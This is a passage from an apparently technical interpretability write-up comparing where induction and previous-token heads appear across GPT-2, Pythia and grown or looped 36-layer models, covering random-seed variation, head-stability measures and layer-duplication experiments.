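GPT-2 small and the 124M model have the same architecture, yet their means differ by 1.8 layers. Some of that difference may come from the tests. Xu names only two main induction heads in Pythia-160M, L5H0 and L8H2, and removing them cut accuracy on Xu's test from 4.7 to 0.05 per cent. Both are among Wang's five, but the mean layer is 6.5 for Xu's two heads and 5.2 for Wang's five. The choice of test and selection rule can therefore move the mean by more than a layer in the same model.

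Training text could also explain part of the difference, but the evidence for this is weak. After 17,600 steps on FineWeb, the 124M model trained for another 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The same five heads passed Xu's threshold before and after, and no others did, so the switch to text like GPT-2's didn't move the heads down towards layers 5 to 7. However, this second phase covered only about half a billion tokens and began long after the heads had formed, so it doesn't show where they would have formed if the model had trained on that text from the start.

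### Comparing the shifts with this variation

The fixed-layer hypothesis predicts layer numbers, so we should compare its errors with the variation measured in layers. For the relative-depth hypothesis, we should measure both as fractions of the model's depth.

| Comparison | Mean layer | Mean relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Range among Wang's three 12-layer models | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Range among all four 12-layer models | 2.6 | 0.24 |
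| Change from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | +5.4 | −0.05 |
| Change from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 large | +12.0 | −0.03 |
| Change from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B | +1.2 | −0.27 |

For GPT-2, both changes in layer number are at least twice the range across 12-layer models, while both changes in relative depth are well within that range.

The evidence from Pythia is weaker. The change of 1.2 layers is small enough to be ordinary variation between models, which is consistent with the fixed-layer hypothesis. The fall in relative depth is evidence against the relative-depth hypothesis, but it is only slightly larger than the range among the four 12-layer models. The individual heads strengthen the case somewhat, since four of Pythia-2.8B's five strongest induction heads have a relative depth below 0.20 and none of the 20 heads in the 12-layer models is below 0.36.

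These ranges are rough. They come from models of different families, so they may overstate the variation within a family. They also come from only three or four models, and more models would probably widen them. Variation may also grow with depth, since the GPT-2 and Pythia means are less than a layer apart at 12 layers but 11.6 layers apart in GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B. If deep models vary that much, one deep model per family is weak evidence for any rule.

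The layer of the most selective previous-token head varies even more, from 3 to 11 across Xu's three 16-layer models. The two-layer difference between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M could therefore easily be unrelated to depth.

### Training runs that differ only in random seed

The cleanest way to measure variation at one depth is to train the same model several times from different random starting weights. EleutherAI has released such runs for small Pythia models as the PolyPythias collection. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares internal representations across nine runs of the six-layer Pythia-70M. But no published study appears to report which layers contain the induction heads or previous-token heads in these runs, or in repeated runs of any full-size language model.

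Repeated runs of two-layer models exist, but the heads in them can't form in different layers from one run to the next. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, one run had its previous-token head at L0H1 and its induction head at L1H0. Another had two previous-token heads, at L0H0 and L0H3, and two induction heads, at L1H1 and L1H3. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) compared three seeds to study when induction heads form, not where. They found that the timing doesn't depend on model size.

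Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, come closest to an answer. They trained 50 copies of each of many small GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five copies of GPT-2 small. To compare runs, they took the attention pattern $A_i^m(p)$ of head $i$ in run $m$ on prompt $p$ and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other run $n$. The head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches:

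$$S_i^m = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $P$ is the set of prompts. A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern in the same layer. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. In models with more layers, runs diverged more in the middle layers.

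Bali and colleagues then let each head match heads in any layer. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, but those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small's induction heads are in its middle layers, so they might well be a layer or so higher or lower in another training run.

That is a guess, because Bali and colleagues don't separate induction heads from other heads. On prompts with no repeated token, an induction head also looks like any other head that attends mostly to the first token, so two heads with closely matching attention patterns may have different functions.

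Xu found that the random seed mattered much more in an eight-layer model. Xu trained the model six times on simple children's stories, mixed with passages that state a secret code and later ask for it. In each run, Xu identified the four heads whose output came to vary most between prompts as the model learned to answer. These heads were all in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 in the other five.

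Ablation confirmed that the unusual run relied on its four layer-0 heads. Removing them cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 left it at 83 per cent. A run with late heads apparently relied on both ends of the network. Removing those late heads cut accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent, and removing four heads in layer 0 cut it to 25 per cent.

The random seed alone can therefore put the same function at opposite ends of a model. But the codes in this task come from a fixed list of 512 tokens, so a layer-0 head could learn to recognise them directly, without a previous-token head. Literal induction on arbitrary tokens needs an earlier head, so it can't move to layer 0 in the same way. How far the seed can move ordinary induction heads in a deep model remains unknown.

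### Three ways to build 36 layers

The most direct evidence that something besides depth affects placement comes from Kapl, Maile and colleagues, in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start and about 3 billion parameters.
- The grown model began with four layers and gained four at a time by duplication until it had 36.
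- The looped model has 28 separate layers. Text passes through ten of them, then twice through a block of eight, then through the last ten, which makes 36 layers of computation.

Each growth step copies the middle four layers and inserts the copies directly after the originals. The step from eight layers to twelve is

$$[0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7] \longmapsto [0,1,2,3,4,5,2,3,4,5,6,7]$$

where the numbers on the right show which old layer each new layer comes from. After that, originals and copies train separately and can drift apart. By the published schedule, the model had only four layers for about the first 2,750 of its 42,400 training steps, and had all 36 for about the last 13,000.

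### Tracing the heads back

Kapl and colleagues measured every head's prefix-matching score with Yin and Steinhardt's test and selected the top 2 per cent (12 of 576 heads) in each finished model. For the grown model, they traced these heads back through the growth steps. Layer 6 of the 12-layer stage, for example, is a copy of layer 2 of the eight-layer stage, which was layer 2 of the original four-layer model. Duplication doesn't change head numbers, so L6H9 in the 12-layer stage descends from L2H9. The researchers used scores from saved versions of the model to find when each line of heads began to do induction.

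The twelve strongest heads in the grown model descend from only four ancestors. Ten belong to the lines of L2H9 and L2H10, which already had high scores before the first duplication. Seven of these are from L2H9's line, and three are copies of L2H10, which is not itself in the top twelve. The other two ancestors had low scores at first, and their lines learned induction later.

The strong induction heads recur at the same head number in layers that are multiples of four apart, from early layers to later ones. This spacing follows from the method. Each growth step moves the layers above the insertion up by four, so a head from layer 2 and its copies can only end up in layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34. Many of the copies were still strong induction heads at the end of training, even though they could have taken on other functions, and this is more informative than the spacing. The copies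 had to readjust, since the early growth steps briefly lowered the model's induction scores.

Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task in a prompt, show a weaker version of the pattern. The twelve strongest descend from eight ancestors, and six of the twelve come from just two of those ancestors. Function-vector heads form later in training than induction heads, so fewer growth steps remain to copy them.

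In the looped model, strong induction heads in the shared block score highly on both passes, eight layers apart. The second pass applies the same weights to the first pass's output, so these weights can do induction at two depths.

The dense model shows no comparable repetition, even though all three models leave out rotary position encoding in every fourth layer. This helps to rule out that omission as the reason induction heads recur every four layers in the grown model.

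### What the experiment shows about depth

The grown and dense models have the same number of layers, the same width and the same training data, but their induction heads are arranged differently. The three models are also about equally capable, averaging 61.3 per cent (dense), 62.9 per cent (grown) and 60.5 per cent (looped) on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Placement therefore depends on how training built the layers as well as on their final number.

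Induction heads can also spread across layers for a reason unrelated to matching words or meanings. In the grown model, they appear in many layers largely because training copied two early heads into later layers. Most released models have their full depth from the start, so this copying can't explain the spread in models such as Gemma-2-2B.

The repeated heads also seem useful. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads with the highest induction scores, the grown and looped models lost more of their ability to use earlier text than the dense model did. They didn't remove the repeated heads one at a time, so some may be redundant.

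They also did not trace previous-token heads. Because growth copies layers in blocks, every descendant of layer 2 has descendants of layers 0 and 1 just below it. Each copied induction head could therefore read from its own copied previous-token head, one or two layers below. Alternatively, all of them could read from one original near the bottom, in which case the gap between the two kinds of head could exceed 30 layers.

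Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once. Chance probably doesn't explain heads that repeat so regularly, but it could explain subtler differences, such as the grown model's higher average score among its top induction heads.

The experiment also doesn't test how ordinary models change with depth. Kapl and colleagues did train dense models of three depths, but these differ in much else:

| Dense model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Training tokens |
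|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24 | 2,048 | 32 | 419 billion |
| 360M | 32 | 960 | 15 | 210 billion |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 16 | 100 billion |

The 3B model also used different training text and a different tokenizer. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would have to train ordinary models from scratch at, for example, 12, 24 and 48 layers, with the same width, data and number of tokens. They would also need several random seeds at each depth, to see whether head positions vary more between depths than between runs at the same depth.
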